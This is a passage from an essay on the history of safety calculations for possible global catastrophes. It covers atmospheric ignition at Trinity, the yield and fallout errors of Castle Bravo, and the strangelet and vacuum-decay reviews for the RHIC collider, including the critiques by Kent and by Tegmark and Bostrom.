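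Nautilus notes that many of the words Buck's article attributes to Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost exactly, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton.

Bethe was in a position to know what the physicists had calculated, but not what Compton had told Buck. Compton may well have named three in a million as the most risk he would accept. Such a limit is a moral and political choice and needs no physics. Some writers on AI risk have since attached his name to the idea. But the evidence does not support the claim that the Manhattan Project calculated a risk just below the limit and went ahead on that basis.

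The figure changed as people repeated it. H. C. Dudley, the professor who revived it in 1975, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. He cited three in a million as the probability that the wartime scientists had accepted, which turned Buck's limit into an estimate. In an addendum to his interview with Bethe, Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

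Bethe's flat denial, published in 1976, responded to this supposed estimate. Officials took the matter seriously enough to ask Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, for a fresh assessment. In a classified letter, Batzel dismissed much of what Dudley had written and reported that "extremely conservative calculations" ruled out a runaway reaction in air or sea, even for bombs of unrealistically high yield. Dudley conceded some points in the *Bulletin* and then raised new scenarios. The editor closed the correspondence, explaining that another reply from Bethe might prolong the dispute.

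### The 1979 analysis

Dudley had also asked for someone to repeat the old calculations with modern computers, and his article seems to have led Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, both at Livermore, to do so. They published the result in a physics journal, where any physicist could check it, whereas LA-602 had been secret for about three decades.

Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, worked out what any atmosphere or ocean would need to carry a wave of fusion over an arbitrarily long distance, and then checked whether the Earth's met those conditions. This was a more general question than the one Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had studied, which was whether a particular fusion reaction would die out. Weaver and Wood considered both waves in which the hot matter and the radiation passing through it have similar temperatures,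 as happens when radiation is trapped, and waves in which the matter is much hotter than the radiation, the case LA-602 mainly dealt with. They also allowed for fusion products that directly set off further fusion in a chain. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a wave "under any circumstances".

This argument is stronger than the one from 1946 because it depends less on a correct guess about how the fire would burn. It still treats the air and sea as flat layers, so although it leaves less room for the "less simple mode of burning" that the 1946 argument left open, the mathematics alone does not rule one out.

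Weaver and Wood also calculated how much more deuterium the ocean would need for a wave of fusion to travel through it. About one hydrogen atom in 6,000 in seawater is deuterium. If the proportion were one in 300, twenty times the actual figure, fusion could spread, but starting it would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons, or 400,000 Tsar Bombas.

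## Why did Castle Bravo explode with two and a half times its predicted yield?

Nobody knows for certain. Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, call the explanation accepted for seventy years false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, and can only guess at what should replace it. That explanation, which Ord and colleagues relied on, was that the bomb's designers had ignored one of the two kinds of lithium in its fuel.

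The same laboratory had produced the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition. By 1954 its physicists had eight more years of experience and had already exploded one large hydrogen bomb, but they still underestimated Bravo's yield. That error raises the question of how much anyone should have trusted the 1946 calculation.

### The forecast and the result

Bravo exploded on a reef at Bikini Atoll at 6.45 in the morning on 1 March 1954. Its yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, is still the largest of any American nuclear test.

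The previous large test had revealed no problem with Los Alamos's yield predictions. The laboratory expected Mike, the 1952 bomb, to yield 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, and it yielded 10.4. But Mike used liquid deuterium, which had to be refrigerated, and the bomb filled a three-storey building. Bravo weighed less than a third as much and used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, that no American hydrogen bomb had used before.

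Sources differ on Bravo's predicted yield. Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6, and Los Alamos National Laboratory gives 6 to 7. The laboratory's own figure deserves the most weight, and 6 megatons fits all three ranges, so the actual yield was about two and a half times the forecast.

Six megatons was only the best estimate of the yield, although the historian Alex Wellerstein calls it the maximum prediction in *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013). In *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) describe a message that Los Alamos sent to the test's scientific leaders on 18 February 1954. The message gave a most probable yield and an upper limit of 15 megatons, which "is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the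 agency, so they had some reason to defend the people who ran the test, but they cite a dated document for this claim.

The task force planned for the maximum predicted yield when protecting people and for the most probable yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who led its scientific group, was more cautious and kept aircraft at a distance based on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths from the explosion itself.

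### The lithium explanation

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its fusion energy from the reaction between deuterium and tritium. Tritium is scarce and decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so the designers arranged for the bomb to make its own as it exploded. Neutrons do this by splitting lithium-6:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + 4.8 MeV

The tritium then fuses with deuterium, which releases 17.6 MeV. A very fast neutron carries about 14 MeV of that energy and can split more lithium.

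Only about 7.6% of natural lithium is lithium-6, and separating it is expensive. According to Brookings, the lithium in Bravo's fuel was 40% lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which in the usual account the designers treated as inert. A fast neutron can split that too:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron − 2.5 MeV

The reaction that makes tritium from lithium-7 absorbs energy and does not occur with neutrons below about 3 MeV. But with 14 MeV neutrons, lithium-7 produces about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6 does. The reaction also releases a neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. In the usual account, the extra tritium led to more fusion, and the resulting neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

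Lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when something hits it hard enough, so Ord and colleagues are wrong to call this "decay". They say that the designers understood the theory of alpha decay but left this case out, but the relevant theory is that of neutron reactions. They also write that lithium-7 contributed the bulk of the explosion's energy. Wellerstein reports that 10 of the 15 megatons came from fission, so lithium-7 could have done this only indirectly, by providing neutrons to split uranium.

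### Did the designers know about the reaction?

The record that Bates and Chadwick assemble shows that physicists could have known about the lithium-7 reaction in 1954, so more preparation might have helped.

By 1952, published data on the excited states of lithium-7 showed that some break up into tritium and helium. Bates and Chadwick conclude that physicists should have expected fast neutrons to produce tritium in this way. Measuring how often this happened was harder because it required a source of 14 MeV neutrons, which were in short supply. Serious interest in how lithium behaves at that energy began only in 1953.

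The first paper to report tritium from this reaction came out on 1 March 1954, the day of the test. In it, G. M. Frye of Los Alamos estimated a cross section of 50 millibarns, compared with the modern value of 302, though his estimate covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By 14 July, another Los Alamos physicist, R. G. Thomas, had estimated 325 ± 75 millibarns, mainly from existing measurements. An experiment later that year confirmed his result.

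The reaction was predictable, and physicists had partly measured it but had not worked out its full size. Four and a half months of work, mostly on existing data, corrected the number. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein doubts that the designers simply forgot lithium-7. He understands that they were unsure how well it would burn, and had already planned another test that would depend on it, without expecting much. The same reader quotes a history of the British hydrogen bomb, according to which Los Alamos noticed the mistake and sent a warning that reached the test site too late. Wellerstein found the story curious and could not confirm it.

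### Why the lithium explanation is probably wrong

Bates and Chadwick report that in calculations with modern Los Alamos codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield. This surprised them, so they asked Livermore to check it. Peter Rambo got similar results with Livermore's codes.

They accept that the treatment of lithium-7 in the early 1950s was very crude, but say that this did not cause an error of a factor of two. They suggest that the fault may have been in the equations of state, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature, and so affect how tightly the bomb compresses its fuel. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Weapon design was moving fast at the time, few documents explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy, and the real reason "may never be fully understood".

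Outsiders cannot easily check the new result, because the details are in an internal Los Alamos report. The two laboratories' codes may also share some data and assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. But Los Alamos has nothing obvious to gain by giving up a specific explanation and admitting that it has no other, and it seems that no full calculation ever supported the old explanation. The old explanation probably caught on because the measured cross section rose more than sixfold within months of the test, when people were looking for a cause.

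Textbooks similarly blamed Kelvin's wrong estimate of the Earth's age on a real gap in the physics of his day, but that gap turned out to have made little difference.

A few more months of preparation would have corrected the lithium-7 cross section, but if the modern calculations are right, the forecast would still have been far too low. To predict the yield correctly, the designers would have had to find a fault that their successors have not identified in seventy years. The fault was probably a modelling error, as Ord and colleagues say, but a mistake in the calculation is also possible.

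### The other Castle shots

Bravo was the first of six explosions in a series called Operation Castle. Sonicbomb, an enthusiasts' website, mentions one bomb that fell far short of its forecast and two that more than doubled theirs. The figures usually published for the six, in the order in which they exploded, are:

| Shot | Forecast, megatons | Actual yield, megatons | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
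| Bravo | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Union | 3–4 | 6.9 | 1.7–2.3 |
| Yankee | 8 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The forecasts are less certain than the yields, and some may have been made before Bravo, so the table cannot show how quickly the designers learned from that test.

Los Alamos designed every bomb in the Castle series except Koon. The four largest of its five bombs yielded between about 1.7 and 2.8 times their forecasts, and only the smallest, Nectar, came close to its forecast. If the errors had been independent, some of the four would probably have fallen short, so a shared mistake is likely.

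The Union test is a further reason to doubt the lithium explanation. Its lithium was reportedly about 95% lithium-6, so ignoring lithium-7 should hardly have affected its forecast, yet it yielded about twice as much as expected. The Romeo test fits the explanation better. It burned natural lithium, which is mostly lithium-7, and had the largest overshoot of all relative to its forecast, so lithium-7 may have contributed to the error.

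Koon came from Livermore, then a new laboratory. Physics and History's *Koon* (2020) traces it to an old Teller design that a group under Harold Brown kept modifying as its calculations improved. Teller worried that his original idea was getting lost, so Livermore prepared a second bomb closer to it. Koon's yield was about a tenth of the forecast. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, Koon's results showed that another bomb in the series would not work either, and the task force cancelled that test.

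It was therefore normal in 1954 for a new hydrogen bomb's yield to differ from the prediction by a factor of about two. Bravo is famous because it was the largest of these bombs and because of the harm its fallout caused.

### The fallout forecast was a separate mistake

The task force had also predicted that no harmful fallout would reach the inhabited islands. Within five hours of the explosion, potentially lethal fallout was landing on uninhabited islands at the northern end of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, and dangerous amounts kept falling for another twelve hours. The Americans evacuated the Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. Brookings reports that people on Rongelap mistook the powdery fallout for snow, and that many played in it and ate it.

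The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 80 miles east of the explosion. One of its 23 crew died. Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, notes a continuing dispute over whether the radiation or the medical treatment killed him. The fallout covered about 7,000 square miles. Documents in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* show that Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to the tests in May 1954. American officials later delayed the Rongelap people's return because the atoll was still unsafe.

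Kunkle and Ristvet argue that neither the unexpected yield nor a change in the wind caused the contamination of the islands, though many accounts blame one or the other. The winds that mattered were within about 10 degrees of the forecast. The higher yield made the contamination worse, but it would have happened anyway, because the size of a mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. Union was less than half as powerful as Bravo, and the top of its cloud was still 45 miles wide after ten minutes.

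The fallout forecast failed because the planners did not expect dangerous fallout from the stratosphere. The explosion carried heavy grains of coral up there, where the cloud spread to a width of 66 miles or more, and the grains soon fell out. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet find most convincing, about 90% of the fallout came from this upper part of the cloud. The planners had assumed that dangerous fallout would come from a column of debris 15 miles wide, reaching up to the base of the stratosphere at about 60,000 feet, and that anything higher would stay up long enough to spread out and lose most of its radioactivity.

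The planners had added safety margins, but they applied them all to a cloud of the wrong shape. They counted fallout for 12 hours after the explosion, although experience suggested that 6 would be enough. They included particles down to 70 thousandths of a millimetre across instead of 100, which doubled the size of the danger zone, and they widened the zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

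More preparation could probably have caught this mistake. After the Mike test in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris, and many concluded that the rest was trapped in the stratosphere. Wellerstein points out that they had measured fallout mainly on islands upwind, while the wind carried most of it north over open sea. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from the stratospheric debris. The planners considered this an academic question because they expected such particles to take more than 12 hours to come down.

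After Bravo, oceanographers prepared a survey of the sea east of Bikini in only about two months and used it to map the fallout from Yankee. A similar survey after Mike might have shown where the missing debris had gone. The planners had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll before Mike, but the apparent lack of fallout from that test, together with budget cuts, encouraged them to avoid evacuating islands before the Castle tests.

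### What Bravo implies for the ignition calculation

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) uses Bravo as a warning against too much confidence in the ignition calculations. The Bravo team had spent much longer on its problem and knew more about fusion than the scientists who made those calculations, but still made a serious error. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculations should have been below 1%, and Bravo makes him doubt that it was.

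The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo forecast was a best estimate, so it was wrong if the true yield was much higher or much lower. The 1946 ignition report needed only an upper limit on the danger. The report's doubled cross section would be a large error in a best estimate, but it overstated the danger, so the conclusion still held.

For safety planning, Los Alamos supplied an upper limit of 15 megatons on Bravo's yield, the closest equivalent to the ignition report's pessimistic assumptions. The actual yield reached that limit but did not exceed it.

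Underestimating the energy gained from fusion by a factor of 2.5 would have eliminated the ignition report's smallest safety factor, 1.6. But a Trinity explosion 2.5 times as powerful as expected would still have been more than a thousand times too weak to heat enough air to the temperature at which that safety factor applies.

One participant in the online discussion *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* judges the wartime physicists more harshly, arguing that they got the right answer by accident, from wrong measurements and a model that left out important processes. "By accident" is unfair, because the physicists designed the calculation to hold even with wrong numbers. But the participant is right that a correct answer does not show that the confidence behind it was justified.

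The fallout forecast is a more worrying precedent for the ignition report than the yield forecast is. Like the ignition report, it used deliberately cautious values to support a claim of safety, and it failed because the danger came from a part of the cloud that the planners had dismissed. Ord and colleagues warn that conservative estimates are not enough, and the fallout forecast illustrates this better than the yield forecast they use as their example. The case against ignition was stronger in one respect, because the limited energy stored in nitrogen provided a second argument, while the fallout planners had nothing comparable.

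None of this gives an error rate that applies to the ignition calculation. Ord picked Bravo because it went wrong, and someone who picked Mike or Nectar would have found a forecast that was nearly right. Across the Castle series, five of the six best estimates were off by a factor of more than one and a half. Bravo provides only two examples of deliberately cautious limits: the yield limit, which held, and the fallout forecast, which did not.

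## What errors were found in the safety reviews of the RHIC collider?

Critics found several errors in the RHIC safety reviews, two of which mattered most. The reviewers called some upper limits on the risk comfortable even though they allowed up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. They also treated the world's survival so far as stronger evidence of safety than it was. The collider was probably never dangerous, and neither error showed that it was.

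RHIC's reviewers had one advantage over the physicists at Trinity and Bikini, because collisions somewhat like RHIC's already occur in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been hitting stars, moons and one another for billions of years. Much of the safety argument depended on how closely those collisions resemble RHIC's.

The collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, fires gold nuclei at each other at almost the speed of light. According to Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000), its purpose was to make a plasma of quarks and gluons, the state of matter in the first microseconds of the universe. Public worry began in July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Wilczek did not find the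 black hole danger credible but mentioned another possible danger, a particle called a strangelet. He added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but reporters kept asking about it.

The laboratory's director, John Marburger, soon asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, which they finished by the end of September. Three theorists at CERN wrote their own paper the same month. Neither group was entirely disinterested, since the first was working at the laboratory's request and CERN was planning similar collisions at the LHC. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, notes that a delay at RHIC could well have had consequences for CERN.

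### Strange matter and vacuum decay

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the lighter ones. No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so when many are packed together, some have to occupy high-energy states. If a few of them turn into strange quarks, they can occupy low-energy states instead, which may lower the total energy despite the extra mass. Strange matter, with roughly equal numbers of all three kinds, could therefore be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would not turn into it by themselves, because many quarks would have to change at once.

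A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. If its charge were positive, it would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly in the solid where it landed. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, and then capture electrons until it was negative again. According to the CERN paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), it might then grow to about a third of a billionth of a gram, sink to the centre of the Earth, and eventually turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

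For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, and small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm. The collider would also have to make a strangelet with a negative charge. The Brookhaven committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), gave theoretical reasons to doubt each of these conditions. For example, a collision between heavy nuclei is so hot that a cold, dense clump is unlikely to form. One model of lower-energy collisions gave one strangelet of a typical size in 10⁴³ collisions, and another gave one in 2 × 10²⁷. The models disagree so widely that neither number deserves much trust, but RHIC would make only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, far too few to expect a strangelet at either rate. Both figures were for positive strangelets, and negative ones would be harder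 to make.

Vacuum decay would be even worse than a strangelet. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If it is not, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The committee also considered black holes, which became a bigger concern at the LHC.

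### The cosmic-ray argument and its weak point

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, had already answered the worry about the vacuum. If collisions could trigger its decay, cosmic rays would have done so long ago. They counted the collisions in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which a bubble of decayed vacuum could have reached us by now. Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, recalls that many cosmic-ray particles have collided there at energies of up to about 10⁸ TeV, about 2.5 million times the energy of a gold collision at RHIC.

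Collisions between heavy nuclei might be more dangerous than those between single protons, so Hut and Rees counted them too. Busza and colleagues rechecked the count and estimated about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at or above RHIC's energy per particle. Gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, but the same formula gives roughly 10³⁵ collisions between gold nuclei.

If nature has made N collisions like the collider's and none has caused an observable disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much more than 1/N. A machine that makes n collisions then has a total risk of about n/N at most.

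But a cosmic ray hitting the Moon differs somewhat from a collision at RHIC. The cosmic ray strikes a nucleus at rest, so the debris keeps moving forwards. At RHIC, two nuclei meet head-on with equal and opposite momentum, so some of the debris may be left almost at rest.

This difference matters a great deal for strangelets, which are probably about as fragile as nuclei, but not for vacuum decay, since a bubble would spread however fast the original particles were moving. In the worst case for strangelets that Dar and colleagues considered, one made on the Moon would fly off at about 99.995% of the speed of light and break up against other nuclei before it could stop, while one made at RHIC could drift into the walls of the machine intact. In that case, the Moon could have survived any number of strangelets that would have destroyed the Earth if RHIC had made them.

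### The argument from the Moon

Busza and colleagues thought this worst case unrealistic and based their argument mainly on the Moon, which has iron-rich rocks and no atmosphere to protect it. They asked what would have happened on the Moon if RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, a chance of 5 × 10⁻¹² per collision.

Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS. At the same chance per collision, these collisions would have made about 5 × 10¹⁶ dangerous strangelets. Most would have moved too fast to survive. The committee assumed that collisions produce strangelets with a range of speeds, a few of them slow relative to the Moon. On the most cautious version of this assumption, about one in ten million, or 5 billion in total, would come to rest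 intact. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, so the risk at RHIC must be at most about 1 in 5 billion.

This limit treats iron as a fair substitute for gold and AGS energy as a fair substitute for RHIC's. The committee had reasons for both substitutions, since most models predict that strangelets form more easily at lower energies. It also worked out what would follow without them. Its first report gave only the numbers of strangelets, and Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, later worked out the limits they implied:

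| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Surviving strangelets on the Moon if RHIC made one | Limit on RHIC's ten-year risk, 1999 | Revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 0.1 | none | none |

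The revised limits are ten times lower because the committee later allowed for the strangelets at RHIC that would also break up before stopping. The collisions in the bottom row, which are the most like RHIC's, give no protection.

The first report also contains some simple numerical errors. It states as a certainty that iron strikes iron on the Moon about 2 × 10¹³ times a second, which is about 300 times too high for its own total of 10²⁸ collisions. The revised version gives 6 × 10¹⁰. The first report also puts RHIC's number of collisions almost eighteen powers of ten below the Moon's, but its figures make the gap just under seventeen. These errors were harmless because the limits did not depend on them, but four eminent physicists missed them in a review of whether the collider could destroy the world.

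### The argument from supernovae

Dar and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which collisions make strangelets only at low speed relative to the centre of the collision. They therefore needed natural head-on collisions like RHIC's, which happen occasionally when two cosmic rays meet in interstellar space. Their inference is as follows, where p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet.

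1. They counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead or gold, at RHIC's energy or above, and only those balanced enough to leave the debris moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light. A strangelet this slow should survive hitting a nucleus.
2. Over the 10 billion years or so that galaxies have existed, such collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space.
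3. A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres. It would sweep up the strangelets in that gas, about 10¹⁶ × p of them.
4. A single strangelet would convert the whole star and release about a hundred times the visible and kinetic energy of a supernova.
5. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again, so p must be less than 10⁻¹⁹.
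6. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year. Its risk is therefore less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 in a billion.

They also considered whether a strangelet might consume a star too slowly to cause an explosion. In that case, stars turning into strange matter would make galaxies brighter than observed. This gives a similar limit, or one a hundred times weaker on the most pessimistic assumptions.

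The limit weakens quickly as energy rises, because very energetic cosmic rays are rare. Dar and colleagues found a safety margin 53,000 times smaller for the lead collisions planned at the LHC, which were to be about thirty times as energetic as RHIC's, and advised more work.

### When is a limit comfortable?

In their first report, Busza and colleagues wrote that the second row of the table (1 in 10,000) and the third still left "a comfortable margin of error". They also put the limit from supernovae a factor of 10⁸ below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". But at that value, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average, with a 63% chance of making at least one.

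Dar and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. A risk of 2 in a billion per year adds up to one expected disaster over that time.

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pointed out these errors soon after the reviews appeared, and in 2015 he suggested how the committee might have gone wrong. Let q be the average number of dangerous strangelets that RHIC would make in ten years. On the assumptions in the second row, the Moon would have suffered 10,000 × q of them, so its chance of escaping them all is

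P(Moon survives) = e^(−10,000q)

If q is 1, the Moon's chance of survival is e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. The Moon's existence therefore rules out only a very high risk, though it looks like overwhelming evidence that RHIC is safe. If q is 1 in 10,000, the Moon's chance of survival is 37%, so its existence is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. At 95% confidence, one could claim only that the risk was below about 1 in 3,300.

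The published version of Kent's critique gave the committee's weakest limit as 1 in 5,000 and its revised limit as 1 in 50,000, both twice the correct figures. Kent corrected them in 2015, twelve years after writing the paper, when Johnson questioned them.

Calling 1 in 10,000 comfortable was a serious mistake, though it did not affect the physics behind the number. Kent believed that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original report. After he complained, the committee withdrew its reassuring descriptions and said it was not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. But Kent knew of no attempt to get a new authorisation, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

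### How low would the limit have to be?

Kent also argued that even the better limits were too weak for the stakes. The limit from supernovae allows a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, or 120 expected deaths among the 6 billion people then alive. The committee's weakest revised limit allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three CERN theorists, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population, but this is a standard way to compare small risks of large losses.

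Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste. These required the risk from rare natural events at a disposal site to stay below one in a million per year, and such an event would typically kill fewer than ten people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

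Kent stressed that the 120 deaths are only an upper limit, and the true risk may well be zero. He also accepted that the benefits of physics might justify some risk, and that theory and observation together might be reassuring enough. He disputed the claim that the limits from observation were enough by themselves.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ derived from supernovae would narrowly fail even this test. Kent was right that the reviewers had not compared their limits with any standard, whether or not 10⁻¹⁵ is the right one.

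### A strangelet that escapes both arguments

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for flaws in the limits themselves. He noted that if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no assurance, whatever speed the strangelets come out at. The limit from the supernova argument varies with the inverse cube of the speed at which strangelets start to break up, so it is eight times weaker if that speed is a twentieth of the speed of light rather than a tenth.

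The most damaging possibility was a short-lived strangelet. A strangelet made in space takes millions of years to become part of a star, and if it decays first, the star is safe. But one made at RHIC needs only about a ten-millionth of a second to reach solid matter, where it could start to grow. The lunar argument covers short-lived strangelets, because a strangelet on the Moon would meet rock just as quickly, and the supernova argument does not depend on what happens to fast debris. But neither argument rules out a strangelet that collisions make only at low speed and that soon decays in empty space.

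Kent and the collider critic Walter Wagner raised this problem with the committee, which accepted it in the revised report. Busza and colleagues called such a strangelet highly contrived but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They still found the theoretical arguments compelling.

This was a modelling error, and it mattered more than the slips. The first report had presented the evidence from nature as decisive even without the theory, but after the revision the case for safety depended on the theory. Kent thought this position might be defensible, but it was not the one Brookhaven had publicised.

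### Why the Earth's survival is weak evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different kind of flaw. The Earth's survival for more than 4 billion years does not show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers in the universe would all live in regions that had escaped it, and would all see a long history without disaster.

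The flaw is most serious for Hut and Rees's argument about the vacuum. A bubble of new vacuum expands at the speed of light, so nobody can see one coming or observe the damage it has done elsewhere. The argument from the Moon's survival has part of the same problem, because a Moon that turned violently into strange matter could have ended life on Earth too. The supernova argument is largely unaffected, because astronomers can safely observe and count the explosions of distant stars.

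Ord and colleagues describe this as a demonstrated flaw in a pivotal safety argument that went unnoticed until RHIC had been running for five years. That is fair for vacuum decay, but the committee's failure to consider short-lived strangelets did more to weaken the argument about strangelets.

### The correction from the date of the Earth's formation

To avoid the problem, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would look different even to survivors if disasters were common. For strangelets and black holes, they used objects whose destruction need not have harmed us. The other planets in our solar system have their normal masses and orbits, astronomers have seen uncollapsed planets around other stars, and some stars are more than 10 billion years old.

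For vacuum decay they used the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that disasters sterilise regions of space at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region survives until time t is then

P(survival to t) = e^(−t/τ)

If τ is short, few regions last long enough to produce a late planet, so almost all observers should find that their planet formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an existing model of when habitable planets formed by the chance that a region survives long enough, then calculated how often an observer's planet would form as late as ours. That chance would be 5% if τ were 2.5 billion years, and only 0.1% if it were 1.1 billion years. They concluded that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years.

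On one reading of the Brookhaven report, natural collisions should cause disasters at least a thousand times more often than accelerators do. Dividing the limit for natural disasters, one in a billion per year, by a thousand gives a limit for accelerator disasters of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per year.

Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) objected that the correction contained "a fundamental error". If a disaster can strike only a planet that already exists, late planets are as likely as early ones to survive for any given time, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about the risk. The argument works only for disasters that could have ruined the region before the planet formed. Kent also questioned the factor of a thousand, writing that under sufficiently cautious assumptions about strangelets, the Brookhaven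 report supports only a factor of ten, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

His objections are much stronger for strangelets than for vacuum decay. A bubble of new vacuum would have ruined the region whether or not the Earth had formed, so the date is relevant evidence. The factor of a thousand is also very cautious for vacuum decay, because vastly more gold collisions have occurred naturally in our past light cone than RHIC could produce. For strangelets, the date is irrelevant, and the evidence must come from the other planets and old stars. How well that evidence applies to RHIC again depends on whether natural strangelets behave like the collider's. One in a trillion is therefore a reasonable limit for vacuum decay but a doubtful one for strangelets.

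Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is about 2,000 times lower than the one from supernovae. The estimated risk was therefore lower after the flaw was found than before, and the original conclusion that RHIC was safe still looks true. The lower limit came from new evidence about planets and from the comparison with natural collisions, since allowing for observer selection could only weaken the evidence from survival. RHIC's own years of safe running are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody would be left to report a disaster.

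### Thirty steps

Ord and colleagues estimate that Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to get from cosmic rays to the risk at RHIC. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

P(¬A) = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003

That is 0.3%, or about 150,000 times the ten-year limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If errors tend to occur together, the chance is lower, but still at least the 1 in 10,000 chance for a single step.

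P(X|¬A) would have to be less than about 1 in 150,000 to keep the floor below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Many errors would do no harm, because Dar and colleagues, like the ignition report, used pessimistic values at almost every step.

The 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and this argument's actual record is worse. One of its roughly 30 steps, the assumption that strangelets would last until a star formed, failed within about a year. Pessimistic values in the other steps could not compensate, because a strangelet that decays before the star forms cannot affect it, however many cosmic rays collide. Once that step failed, P(X|¬A) depended mainly on the theoretical case against negatively charged strangelets.

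## How did the LHC safety review guard against errors in its own argument?

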